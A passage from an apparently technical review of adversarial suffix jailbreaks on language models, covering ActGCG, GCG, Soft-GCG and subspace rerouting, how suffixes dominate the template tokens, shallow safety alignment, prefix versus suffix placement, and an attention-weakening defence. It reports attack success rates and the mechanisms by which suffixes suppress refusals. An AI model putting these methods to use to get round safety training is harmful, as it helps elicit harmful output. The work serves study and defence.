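Transfer improved greatly when a larger model rewrote the suffix as readable text after 125 steps and the search continued from there. With GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, the suffix found on Gemma-2-2B succeeded on 96.7% of new prompts for that model and all 30 for Gemma-2-9B. Rewriting only at the end of the search was less successful on Gemma-2-2B, with success rates of 70% using GPT-5.5 and 0% using Llama-3.1-8B.

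A likely explanation is that readable text can ask for German, which works on any model that understands the request, whereas gibberish may depend on peculiarities of one model. Akar also started some searches from the words "Please answer in German", which made little difference to the final success rate. He doesn't report how well this instruction works without optimisation, so it's unclear how much the search adds.

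### Soft tokens

Replacing the 20 real tokens with soft tokens at $\alpha=1$ raised success from 53.3% to 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B and from 80.0% to 93.3% on Qwen3-1.7B. Much of the difficulty at this strength therefore comes from the restriction to real tokens. At $\alpha=2$, soft tokens still did slightly better on Gemma-2-2B (93.3% against 86.7%), but on Qwen3-1.7B they succeeded on only 70.0% of prompts because some answers were empty.

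Akar tried to turn the soft tokens into text by replacing each with the nearest token in the vocabulary, but none of the resulting suffixes produced German. Moving gradually towards real tokens during the search may work better. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) does this with Soft-GCG, which optimises mixtures of tokens and slowly lowers their temperature until each is almost a single token. Soft-GCG took 2.5 minutes where GCG took 81, and its success rate, measured by checking for refusal phrases, was at least as high. However, its target was an output string, and nobody seems to have tried it on ActGCG's loss.

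ActGCG is a bachelor's project on models with at most 4 billion parameters, apart from the transfer tests on Gemma-2-9B. Most results come from a single random seed. With 30 prompts, a success rate of 86.7% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70% to 95%. Akar tested only two behaviours and does not claim that his choice of layers is the best.

### A weaker result for refusal

The second behaviour was refusal. Akar built a vector from the difference between harmful and harmless requests and aimed for states with less of it. The results on 22 harmful requests depended strongly on the judge:

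| Method | Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | Gemma-2-2B, no refusal phrase | Qwen3-1.7B, HarmBench | Qwen3-1.7B, no refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ActGCG | 27.3% | 90.9% | 40.9% | 90.9% |
| GCG | 13.6% | 36.4% | 50.0% | 100% |

Without a suffix, the HarmBench rate was between 4.5% and 13.6% across the four models, so ActGCG had some effect, but was no better than GCG overall. Doubling the steps to 500 raised ActGCG's HarmBench rate to 31.8% on Gemma-2-2B and 54.5% on Qwen3-1.7B.

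The target is part of the problem. When Akar added the vector directly to Gemma-2-2B's states, the HarmBench rate never exceeded 50%, while German reached 90% success. The loss also fell about as far for refusal as for German. His tentative explanation is that the vector has more to do with avoiding stock phrases than with providing what was requested.

Universal suffixes for refusal worked on some new requests but transferred poorly between models. The suffix from Gemma-2-2B had a HarmBench rate of 31.8% on new requests and 0% on Gemma-2-9B. Rewriting it as readable text did not help, perhaps because no plain instruction suppresses refusal as effectively as asking for German changes the language.

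### Subspace Rerouting

Winninger and colleagues had reported much higher success rates on refusal in 2025. They tested three versions of SSR on four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Probe-SSR uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained to separate states on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. The probes were over 95% accurate from the third layer onwards. Steering-SSR aims for a chosen alignment with the refusal direction, the difference between the average states for the two kinds of request. Attention-SSR tries to reduce the output of a few attention heads that contribute to refusals.

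Probe-SSR succeeded in 80% to 91% of cases. Steering-SSR reached 95% on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weakly protected model, but only 40% to 54% on the other three. Attention-SSR reached only 14% to 34% on those three, even counting multiple attempts. The gap between Probe-SSR and Steering-SSR is puzzling because the probes had learned almost the same direction that Steering-SSR uses. Winninger and colleagues suspect that they chose a poor loss for Steering-SSR.

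Akar could not reproduce the reported success rates of Steering-SSR. He judged the published outputs again and also ran the method on Gemma-2-2B, using the loss from the published code. The HarmBench success rate was 4.5% with one template token in the loss and 22.7% with all of them, compared with the reported 54%. No response in either case contained a stock refusal phrase.

Akar attributes the discrepancy to the judge. GCG also scored lower on the same model in his tests (13.6%) than in Winninger and colleagues' (53%), which supports this explanation. But the studies also used different requests and settings, so the judge may not explain the whole gap.

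Another of Winninger and colleagues' experiments says more about how a model represents refusal. They used a three-token suffix on Llama 3.2 1B and varied the number of layers in the loss:

| Layers in the loss | Success |
|---|---|
| One, about a third of the way through the model | 0% |
| The same layer and one near the end | 54% |
| Both, and one in between | 100% |

When the search targeted a single layer, it moved the state to the harmless side of the probe, but the state moved back in the following layers and the model refused. The model can evidently restore the distinction between harmful and harmless from information that the suffix did not change. From about two-thirds of the way through the model, the refusal directions of different layers were almost parallel, so a change made there was more likely to last.

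Steering vectors had a similar problem. When Winninger and colleagues added them at four layers, the states drifted back towards refusal between those layers, but with an optimised suffix they stayed on the non-refusal side. The overall distribution of states was similar whether the model was given the suffix or random tokens in the same place, while steering moved the states further from normal. Winninger and colleagues suspect that later layers correct steered states because no ordinary input would produce them. However, the comparison used different strengths for the two methods, so it doesn't prove that text produces more stable changes in general.

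### One state or the whole run?

Cakar and colleagues used a similar loss to ask whether refusal depends on one state or on many. Their method, Activation-Guided GCG, takes a refusal direction $r$ and minimises the average squared projection over a set $S$ of layers and positions:

$$\mathcal L_S(u)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(\ell,j)\in S}\left(\frac{h_j^{(\ell)}(x(u))\cdot r}{\|r\|}\right)^2$$

In the "Single" version, $S$ contains the state at one layer and one position. "Layer" covers all positions in one layer, "Token" covers one position in all layers, and "All" covers every position in every layer. A fifth version, "Negative", minimises the unsquared projection at a single state, so the projection can fall below zero.

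Two almost identically worded abstracts about this method draw opposite conclusions. The listing for an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, reports that targeting a single layer and position works better than global suppression, and concludes that refusal is localised. In the AAAI symposium version, published in June 2026, Cakar and colleagues report that global suppression works better and conclude that refusal is distributed.

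Each claim fits a different set of results. Kehe, Cakar and Guan (2025), in *Improving GCG*, a course paper at Harvard, published an earlier set for the same five versions. Both papers optimised one suffix per version on Llama-2-7B for 200 steps and tested it on new requests:

| Version | 2025, no refusal phrase | 2025, HarmBench | 2026, no refusal phrase | 2026, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
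| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 39% | 0% |
| GCG | 76% | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| Single | 82% | 6% | 84% | 4% |
| Negative | 82% | 1% | 81% | 3% |
| Layer | 71% | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| Token | 74% | 1% | 76% | 0% |
| All | 75% | 0% | 91% | 1% |
| Direct removal of the direction | 98% | 56% | 98% | 62% |

The group's later paper used different training requests and one direction for all layers instead of a separate direction for each layer. "All" ranked first by the phrase check in that paper, up from fourth in the earlier one. It also led by another judge, LlamaGuard, with 9% against 6% for "Single". "Single" did better than "All" by HarmBench in both papers.

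The newer data therefore support the claim about global suppression according to only two of the three judges, and no suffix exceeded 9% according to the two stricter judges. Because each version had only one suffix, such small differences may be due to chance.

Even if one option clearly worked best, that would not settle where refusal is located. A suffix that changes one state also changes others, so success with "Single" doesn't show that the single state was responsible. "All" includes the request's own positions, where a suffix can't change anything. Cakar and colleagues also acknowledge that "All" may do better simply because it gives the search a richer gradient. Winninger and colleagues' experiment with different numbers of layers is better evidence that changing refusal at one point isn't always enough, although it used a different, smaller model.

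### Prompts that excite a chosen feature

Searching for tokens that produce a chosen internal state can also show what a given part of a model responds to. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) search for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature, such as a neuron (one of the numbers inside a feed-forward sublayer) or a direction in the residual stream. The term "dreaming" comes from a similar technique for image models.

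Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO) extends GCG with a fluency penalty. The best weight for this penalty varies between features, so EPO keeps eight prompts at a time, each with a different weight. At each step, it makes 32 variants of each prompt and selects the best variant for each weight. This produces prompts ranging from natural ones with moderate activation to gibberish with high activation. Every 30 steps, EPO discards all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck.

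One neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B responded strongly to phrases that introduce examples. EPO found the expected "for example" and "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Combinations like "i.e. for example" activated the neuron even more strongly, but people rarely write these, so a search through ordinary text would probably miss them. At similar fluency, EPO's prompts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those found by scanning 500 million tokens of text.

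Looking only at the strongest prompts can be misleading, because the "example" neuron also responded to many unrelated prompts, though with activations below 5. The search is also unreliable. Over 60 runs on this neuron, the highest activation found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2.

Thompson and colleagues also chose 50 random directions in each of seven layers and searched for prompts that produced states aligned with them. EPO achieved higher alignment than the best of 100 million tokens of ordinary text, though slightly lower alignment when its prompts had to be reasonably fluent. Alignment was lowest in the middle layers. Twelve free tokens can thus partly align a state with an arbitrary direction, but partial alignment is a much weaker requirement than reaching a particular state.

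Winninger and colleagues later applied the same idea to the refusal direction. They searched for words to complete the phrase "How to create a" that would bring the state closer to this direction. One run returned words such as "scam" and "malware", and another returned slurs. The search shows which inputs cause the direction, whereas multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix shows which words it makes the model more likely to produce.

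### From text back to steering vectors

Akar also tested the reverse, whether a vector can reproduce the effect of a text. He measured how each suffix he had found for Gemma-2-2B changed the states at the closing template tokens, then removed the suffix and added this difference as a steering vector. At strength 1, adding each prompt's own difference produced German answers in 50.0% of cases, and adding the average difference over all 30 prompts produced them in 66.7%. At strength 2, the rates were 63.3% and 80.0%.

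Averaging probably helps because it cancels side effects specific to individual suffixes. But the suffixes themselves had succeeded on 86.7% of these prompts, so the vectors lost part of the effect, perhaps because the model can no longer attend directly to a suffix while it writes the answer. Adding the differences at four layers may also make the total change too large, since each layer's input already includes the changes made at earlier layers.

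*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a condition under which a single change to an existing state can exactly match the effect of an added prompt token on the output of one attention layer. The match holds for all states whose queries differ only in directions that do not affect it. For other states, the error is at most a constant times their distance from this family, measured after multiplication by $W_Q$.

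A prompt's effect usually varies across positions, which a constant vector can't imitate. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) therefore lets the steering strength vary by token and fits these strengths to the states that a prompt produces.

### What a match proves

A trigger that brings the model's states close to steered ones may still not cause the same behaviour. ActGCG compares only the states at the template tokens, in four layers, and the remaining differences can grow in later layers. Those layers can also attend to the trigger, which the steered run does not contain, so even an exact match at the template tokens after one layer could disappear in the next.

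In Akar's results, loss did not reliably predict success. The loss was about as low for refusal as for German, but refusal succeeded much less often. Rewriting the suffix for German raised the success rate without clearly lowering the final loss. Soft tokens reached a lower loss than real ones, yet on Qwen3-1.7B at $\alpha=2$ they produced fewer German answers (21 of 30, compared with 29 of 30). If the target states themselves lead to empty answers in that setting, the real tokens may have worked because they missed the target. This is a guess, because Akar tested the target directly only on Gemma-2-2B.

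Matching behaviour is even weaker evidence of matching states. GCG produced German answers on up to 25 of 30 prompts without any target for the internal states. In the Harvard course paper, Kehe and colleagues measured how far the states under each suffix were from those after direct removal of the refusal direction. The plain request, which the model often refused, was closer (about 360) than any of the suffixed ones (380 to 430). The suffixes made refusals less common while moving the states further from the ones they were supposed to imitate. (The same table contains cosine similarities slightly above 1, which is impossible, so its numbers need some caution.)

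Akar describes his results as support for an equivalence between suffixes and steering vectors. For German, they show that both can produce the same behaviour on most prompts, but not that the suffix works because its states resemble the steered ones. One test would be to check whether prompts with a lower remaining loss are more likely to get a German answer. Akar plots the loss for each prompt and marks which answers were German, but does not calculate this relationship. Another test would be to compare successful suffixes from ordinary GCG, which does not optimise for this resemblance, with random suffixes of the same length. If the successful suffixes bring the states closer to the steered ones than the random ones do, the resemblance probably matters.

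## How an optimised suffix dominates the last positions before the answer

ActGCG optimises suffixes to produce chosen states at the closing template tokens. Ordinary GCG has no such target, but Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on the model's computation and found that GCG suffixes also work mainly through those tokens. They also found that suffixes contributing more to the last template token tend to work on more requests.

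### Causal influence and its substitutes

A part of a model's computation has a causal influence on the answer if changing that part, and letting the rest of the computation continue from there, changes the answer. If $M$ is a measure of the outcome, such as the share of harmful answers, the size of the influence is

$$\Delta M=M(\text{run with the change})-M(\text{ordinary run})$$

The result depends on the details of the change. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) points out that researchers often don't state important choices, such as whether they replace a value with zero, an average or a value from another input.

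Attention weights, gradients and correlations are easier to obtain but can be misleading. Attention sinks receive much of a head's attention but contribute almost nothing, and a gradient can be a poor estimate of the effect of replacing a whole token. Two quantities can also be correlated because both depend on a third.

Suppose that one head at the last template token attends to three tokens. All numbers are invented, and the value vectors already include multiplication by $W_O$:

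| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0.5 | $(-2,\ 4)$ | $(-1,\ 2)$ |
| Suffix | 0.4 | $(10,\ 0)$ | $(4,\ 0)$ |
| Template | 0.1 | $(10,\ 0)$ | $(1,\ 0)$ |
| Sum | 1 | | $(4,\ 2)$ |

The request has the largest weight, but the suffix makes the largest contribution. Neither column shows what the answer would be without the suffix.

### Attention knockout

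Attention knockout tests whether the model needs a particular route between positions. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) introduced it to find the layers in which information about a fact's subject reaches the last position. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model normally and record the outcome.
2. Choose the positions that send information, the positions that receive it, and the layers to change.
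3. In those layers, set the attention scores between these positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, as the causal mask does for later positions.
4. Run the model again and compare the outcomes.

In the example, cutting off the suffix token removes 0.4 of the attention. The softmax then gives the request a weight of 0.83 and the template token 0.17, so the head's output changes from $(4,2)$ to $(0,\,3.33)$. The head would produce the same output if the suffix token were not in the input.

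Any knockout disturbs the model to some extent. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) therefore compares each one with knockouts of other connections in the same layers.

### Activation patching

Activation patching copies internal values from one run into another:

1. Run a prompt that produces the behaviour and save the chosen values.
2. Take a closely matched prompt that does not produce the behaviour.
3. Run the second prompt, replace its values with the saved ones, and let the later computation continue.
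4. Check whether the behaviour appears.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) adds a useful check on the code: a run in which nothing is replaced should reproduce the original result exactly.

A knockout can show that a route is necessary, and patching can show that the copied values are sufficient, but neither result implies the other. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified single-block model. If several components each carry enough information to change the output, copying any one of them changes it, but removing any one makes no difference because the others remain.

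### Cutting the suffix off from the template tokens

Ben-Tov and colleagues worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B. They ran 300 GCG searches, each for a single request, and added suffixes from intermediate steps to obtain 1,200 suffixes of 20 tokens. They paired each suffix with each of 741 harmful requests, which gave nearly 900,000 prompts. A classifier graded each answer from 0 to 1, and they counted grades of at least 0.65 as successes. They repeated the critical tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 suffixes for each model.

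The knockout experiment used a sample of 1,000 successful attacks. Blocking all attention from the suffix to the closing template tokens, in every layer, made nearly all of them fail. Blocking attention from the suffix to the opening words of the answer only occasionally made them fail.

Part of this result follows from the architecture. The model predicts the first answer token from the last template token. Once all the template tokens are cut off from the suffix, their states depend only on one another and on the text before the suffix. These are the states the model would compute without a suffix, except that the template is 20 positions further from the request. The model therefore begins its answer much as it would after the plain request, usually with a refusal.

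Tests in which the researchers wrote the start of the answer are more informative. When they forced the answer to begin with "Sure", or with dummy tokens such as spaces or punctuation, the knockout still made nearly all attacks fail. When they supplied a complete affirmative opening, the knockout made more than 60% of attacks fail for most suffixes. The suffix must therefore do more than get the model to start with the right words.

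### Restoring a failed attack

The patching experiment used 300 pairs of attacks on the same request, one successful and one failed. In the failed run, Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced the attention outputs at the template tokens, in all layers, with those from the successful run. The failed attack then succeeded in most pairs. Extending the patch into the answer helped slightly more, with most of the added gain coming from the first few answer tokens.

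This patch gives the template tokens the same states as in the successful run. The tokens are the same in both runs, the patch replaces all their attention outputs, and everything else in a layer works on each position separately. Under greedy decoding, which the experiment used, the first answer token must therefore also be the same. The experiment adds the finding that the rest of the answer is usually harmful too, even though the only suffix the answer tokens can attend to is the failed one.

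| Run | States at the template tokens | Suffix visible to the answer tokens | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | Influenced by the successful suffix | Successful suffix | Always |
| Knockout | Almost as without a suffix | Successful suffix | Almost never |
| Patching | Copied from the successful attack | Failed suffix | In most pairs |

The states at the template tokens thus matter more than any information the answer tokens receive directly from the suffix. But the copied attention outputs also include information the template tokens received from the request, so patching does not isolate the suffix's contribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists copying several related variables at once as one of the main risks of patching.

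### The dominance score

To find out how much of the attention output comes from the suffix, Ben-Tov and colleagues split it into one contribution per token. At the last template position, $n$, the contribution of token $i$ in a given layer is

$$c_i=\sum_{r}\alpha_{ni}^{(r)}\,h_i\,W_V^{(r)}W_O^{(r)}$$

where $r$ runs over the heads and $W_O^{(r)}$ is the part of $W_O$ that belongs to head $r$. (The formula leaves out the rescaling steps and bias terms.) The layer's whole attention output is the sum $Y=\sum_i c_i$. The dominance score of a group of tokens $G$ is the part of its contribution that points in the direction of $Y$, as a share of the length of $Y$:

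$$D_G=\frac{\big(\sum_{i\in G}c_i\big)\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}$$

The scores of all tokens add up to 1, because

$$\sum_i D_i=\frac{\big(\sum_i c_i\big)\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}=\frac{Y\cdot Y}{\|Y\|^2}=1$$

In the example, $Y=(4,2)$ and its squared length is 20:

$$\begin{aligned}D_{\text{request}}&=\frac{(-1)\cdot4+2\cdot2}{20}=0\\ D_{\text{suffix}}&=\frac{4\cdot4+0\cdot2}{20}=0.8\\ D_{\text{template}}&=\frac{1\cdot4+0\cdot2}{20}=0.2\end{aligned}$$

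The request receives half of the attention but has a score of zero, because its contribution is at right angles to the total. A contribution that points against the total has a negative score, so the other scores add up to more than 1.

Ben-Tov and colleagues say that a group of tokens "hijacks" the context when its score is much higher than the other groups' scores. In one example on Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the contribution of the harmful request began to fade after about layer 7, and the GCG suffix dominated from about layer 15. Neither happened when a row of exclamation marks replaced the suffix.

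They then compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of text of similar length, placing each after 30 harmful requests. The other texts were random words or characters, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions, demands for a harmless opening such as a greeting, and handwritten jailbreak instructions. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, the GCG suffixes' dominance was more than 1.5 times that of the other texts. Successful GCG attacks also strongly suppressed the request's contribution.

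The handwritten jailbreaks had lower scores, so unusually high dominance is probably a feature of GCG suffixes rather than a requirement for every jailbreak. It doesn't guarantee success either, since the scores of failed GCG attacks varied widely.

### Why some suffixes work on many requests

Although each search used only one request, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the 741 requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. To see whether dominance explains these differences, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated the average dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of requests and compared it with the suffix's success rate.

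The rank correlation was strongest in layers 18 to 21. It was 0.55 in layer 20 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62), and there was no correlation in the first and last layers. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest correlation was 0.62, in layer 21. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers measured dominance on a single request, and when they included only attacks that the model had refused, so the high score is not simply a result of the attack succeeding.

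Dominance and success rate could be correlated even if neither causes the other, because some of the suffixes came from intermediate steps of a search. Dominance rises as a search proceeds, and the success rate may rise too. Several suffixes can also come from the same search, so they are not fully independent and the true confidence interval is probably wider. Comparing only the final suffix of each search would avoid both problems.

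Changing dominance directly gives better evidence than a correlation. In the same paper, searches that also rewarded attention to the suffix produced suffixes that worked on more requests on all three models. But Ben-Tov and Sharif later found no consistent benefit from this added reward on Gemma-3-12B.

### Weakening the dominant contributions

Reducing the suffix's dominance can serve as a defence. Ben-Tov and colleagues' method needs no training and does not require identifying the suffix in the prompt. It takes every contribution from a token of the user's message to a closing template token, in each head and layer, and multiplies the 1% with the highest attention weights by 0.1.

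The researchers tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that 60% had originally succeeded. They also measured general performance with AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers to harmless requests with a reference model's, and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | AlpacaEval win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 60.0% → 9.3% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
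| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% → 16.3% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% → 23.7% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

Attack success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6.4, and performance fell slightly on both tests for all three models. The paper's text gives a factor of up to 10 and a performance loss of at most 2%, but Gemma-2-2B lost 2.2 points on AlpacaEval.

The suffixes in this test came from searches against unprotected models. An attacker who knows about the defence could run the search with it switched on, and might find a suffix that spreads its influence over more contributions. The test therefore shows that the strongest contributions matter to existing suffixes, but not that the defence would withstand suffixes optimised against it.

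### Safety training and the start of the answer

A suffix that changes the states just before the answer has a particular advantage if refusals depend mainly on the first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that they do. Their argument separates the first token from the rest in the probability of a harmful answer $y$ to a request $x$:

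$$P(y\mid x)=P(y_1\mid x)\;P(y_2,y_3,\dots\mid x,y_1)$$

Training can make this product small by reducing only the first factor. The model then refuses in ordinary use, but may continue a harmful answer once the first token is in place.

To test this, Qi and colleagues had Llama and Gemma models process harmful answers to 330 requests. At each token, they measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and those of its base model, the version without safety training. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

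They also forced base models to begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". This reduced the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B, making models without safety training appear almost as safe as those with it. Conversely, when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2-7B continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

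Qi and colleagues then trained this Llama model further on examples in which an answer starts harmfully and switches to a refusal. The results were:

| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Before further training | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

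The model's AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. These results support the idea that GCG exploits shallow safety training, although extra refusal training might have helped even without the harmful openings. GCG also remained much more successful than supplying the opening words.

That difference fits Ben-Tov and colleagues' knockout results. Most attacks failed when the suffix was cut off from the template tokens, even with an affirmative opening already in place, which suggests that the suffix does more than induce that opening. When the opening was supplied, attacks also succeeded more often with GCG suffixes than with a row of exclamation marks. One possible reason is that every answer token can attend to the template tokens, so altered states there can keep affecting the answer after the first few words.

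Later work suggests why training tends to have this shallow effect. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives conditions under which gradient descent mainly changes the early answer tokens and leaves later predictions close to those of the base model. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the effect to a training signal that weakens as the answer goes on.

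Other training methods affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100. Average suppression was 3.3 with standard training and 9.0 with the paper's staged method. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports high divergence from the base model throughout the reasoning and the answer.

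Letting users write the start of the answer is still a risk. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models and 8 commercial ones, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and warns against services that allow it. Even if refusal is shallow, other things a model learns in safety training may not be. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that finding refusal in a few components does not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

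### How well the explanation holds up

Interventions can put a model into states that no ordinary input produces, and its behaviour in those states may be uninformative. The knockout avoids much of this problem because it leaves the template tokens' states almost as they would be without a suffix. A mismatch arises only later, when the answer tokens attend both to the suffix and to template states that do not reflect it.

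The defence is less natural because it makes the weights add up to less than 1, whereas they add up to exactly 1 in every ordinary run. In the three-token example, multiplying the suffix's contribution by 0.1 changes the output to $(0.4,\,2)$. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that setting activations to zero can take a model far from its usual states, and scaling them down to a tenth is close to setting them to zero. The small changes on AlpacaEval and MMLU suggest that the disturbance is mild on ordinary prompts, but the contributions weakened in a GCG prompt are more extreme.

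A suitable control would weaken an equal number of randomly chosen contributions in the same layers. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) used similar controls on single attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Five heads had a larger effect on a copying task than random heads or other heads in the same layers, but it was unclear whether their effect was specific to that task.

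The dominance score describes one layer's attention output and does not measure a causal effect. In the example, the request has a score of 0, but removing its contribution would change the output from $(4,2)$ to $(5,0)$. Even a contribution with a high score may have no effect on the answer if later layers reverse it or do not use it. The score is also relative to the total, so another large contribution can lower the request's share without changing the vector the request contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge that they measured size rather than the specific directions the suffix amplifies, and that the role of the feed-forward sublayers remains open.

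The study covers one family of attacks on models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most of the analysis uses a single 2-billion-parameter model. Independent evidence is mostly indirect. *Attention Slipping* (2025) also found that models attend less and less to the harmful part of a request as a GCG search proceeds, and reports the same pattern for other jailbreaks. This is consistent with the request's fading contribution, but the evidence comes from attention weights. The request's harmfulness may also remain detectable elsewhere in the model, since *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that jailbreaks exploit from others that stay robust.

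Two studies that did not use optimised suffixes support the special role of the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The states at these tokens separated harmful from harmless content much more clearly than those at the last ordinary answer token.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) studied models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from internal states at final positions, then applied it at every position. In poorly protected models, the predicted probability of refusal stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the template tokens that end the reasoning. The probe's readings during the reasoning may be less reliable because it wasn't trained on those positions, but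 an intervention also supported the importance of the drop. A small set of attention heads lowered the refusal score at those template tokens, and switching them off reduced attack success to below 10%.

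## Prefix, infix or suffix: what placement changes in practice

A prefix can change every internal state from its own position onwards, including those at the request's tokens, while a suffix leaves the request's states unchanged. This wider reach could make prefixes more effective, and an early experiment with trained vectors suggests that they are, but with real tokens neither placement consistently succeeds more often.

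### Trained vectors before and after the input

Li and Liang compared placements in 2021. They trained GPT-2 Medium to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences by adding free vectors and leaving the model's weights alone. The vectors stood either before the table or between the table and the sentence to be written. Li and Liang call the second version "infix-tuning", but since these vectors follow all the imposed tokens, they form a suffix in the terms used here. BLEU and ROUGE-L measure how closely the output matches reference texts:

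| Free vectors | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Before the table | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| After the table, 1 vector | 67.9 | 69.4 |
| After the table, 10 vectors | 67.2 | 69.9 |
| After the table, 20 vectors | 66.7 | 70.0 |
| Before the table, embeddings only, 10 vectors | 62.2 | 66.4 |

Li and Liang believe that the prefix did better because it can affect the activations of both the table and the sentence, whereas the later vectors can affect only those of the sentence. This explanation fits the causal order, but they did not test it separately, and the gap is only two to three BLEU points. In the first four rows, the vectors replace the internal states at the free positions in every layer. In the last row, they replace only the embeddings, which makes them soft tokens in the strict sense. That restriction lowered the score by 7.5 points, so how freely the vectors could be set mattered more than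 where they were placed.

The task may also favour a prefix. Unlike a jailbreak, which only has to change one answer, the same vectors had to work for every table, so it helped to change how the model processes tables in general.

### GCG at the front and at the end

Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, tested real tokens. For each of 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they ran GCG once with the free positions before the request and once with them after it. They did this on five chat models with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. They then moved each finished trigger to the other end of the request and tried again:

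| Model | Prefix | Prefix, there or moved to the end | Suffix | Suffix, there or moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |

Prefixes did better on Qwen2.5 and suffixes did better on the other four models. The average rates across all five were 52% for prefixes and 56% for suffixes.

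Most of the gaps are too small to interpret. With 100 requests and success rates near 40%, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about 13 points between two independent sets of runs, so the gaps of 5 points on Llama 2 and 8 points on Vicuna could be due to chance. Only Mistral shows a clear difference, 23 points in favour of suffixes. The 15-point gap on Qwen2.5 is just outside the margin, which is weak evidence when there are five comparisons. Because both searches used the same requests, a request-by-request comparison would be more precise, but Eddoubi and colleagues report only totals.

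### Moving a finished trigger

Moving a trigger changes which tokens can attend to which, as well as the trigger's distance from the answer. Suppose a three-token suffix to "Name a French river" moves from positions 8–10 to positions 4–6, in front of the request. Its tokens can no longer attend to the request, but the request's tokens can now attend to them. The search chose the trigger's tokens for the first arrangement, so there is no particular reason for them to work in the second.

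Eddoubi and colleagues count a trigger as successful if it works in either place, and conclude that tests with a fixed position underestimate the risk. But two placements are two attempts. If $A$ is success in the original place and $B$ success in the other, then

$$P(A\text{ or }B)=P(A)+P(B\text{ and not }A)\ge P(A)$$

The combined success rate can never be lower than the rate for a single attempt, whatever the second attempt is. Showing that position matters would require comparing moving the trigger with another kind of second attempt, such as a new GCG run in the original position, and the paper does not include this comparison. It does show that a tester who tries only one arrangement will miss some successes.

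Moving failed prefixes to the end works much more often on some models than on others. It worked for 16 of 17 prefixes on Vicuna but only 1 of 65 on Llama 2.

Vicuna also stands out in the transfer tests, in which triggers optimised on one model were tried on another. Prefixes from the other four models succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests to Vicuna, and suffixes on 15% to 25%, when left in their original place. When the suffixes were moved to the front, they succeeded on a further 36% to 49% of requests. These gaps are too large to be chance, and they are similar for all four source models. Vicuna may be vulnerable to any unfamiliar text in front of a request. Testing random tokens in the same place would show whether the optimisation contributed anything.

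The pattern does not extend to other targets. On Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, triggers from other models almost never worked as either prefixes or suffixes. On Mistral, triggers from three of the four source models worked better as suffixes than as prefixes.

### Spreading tokens through the request

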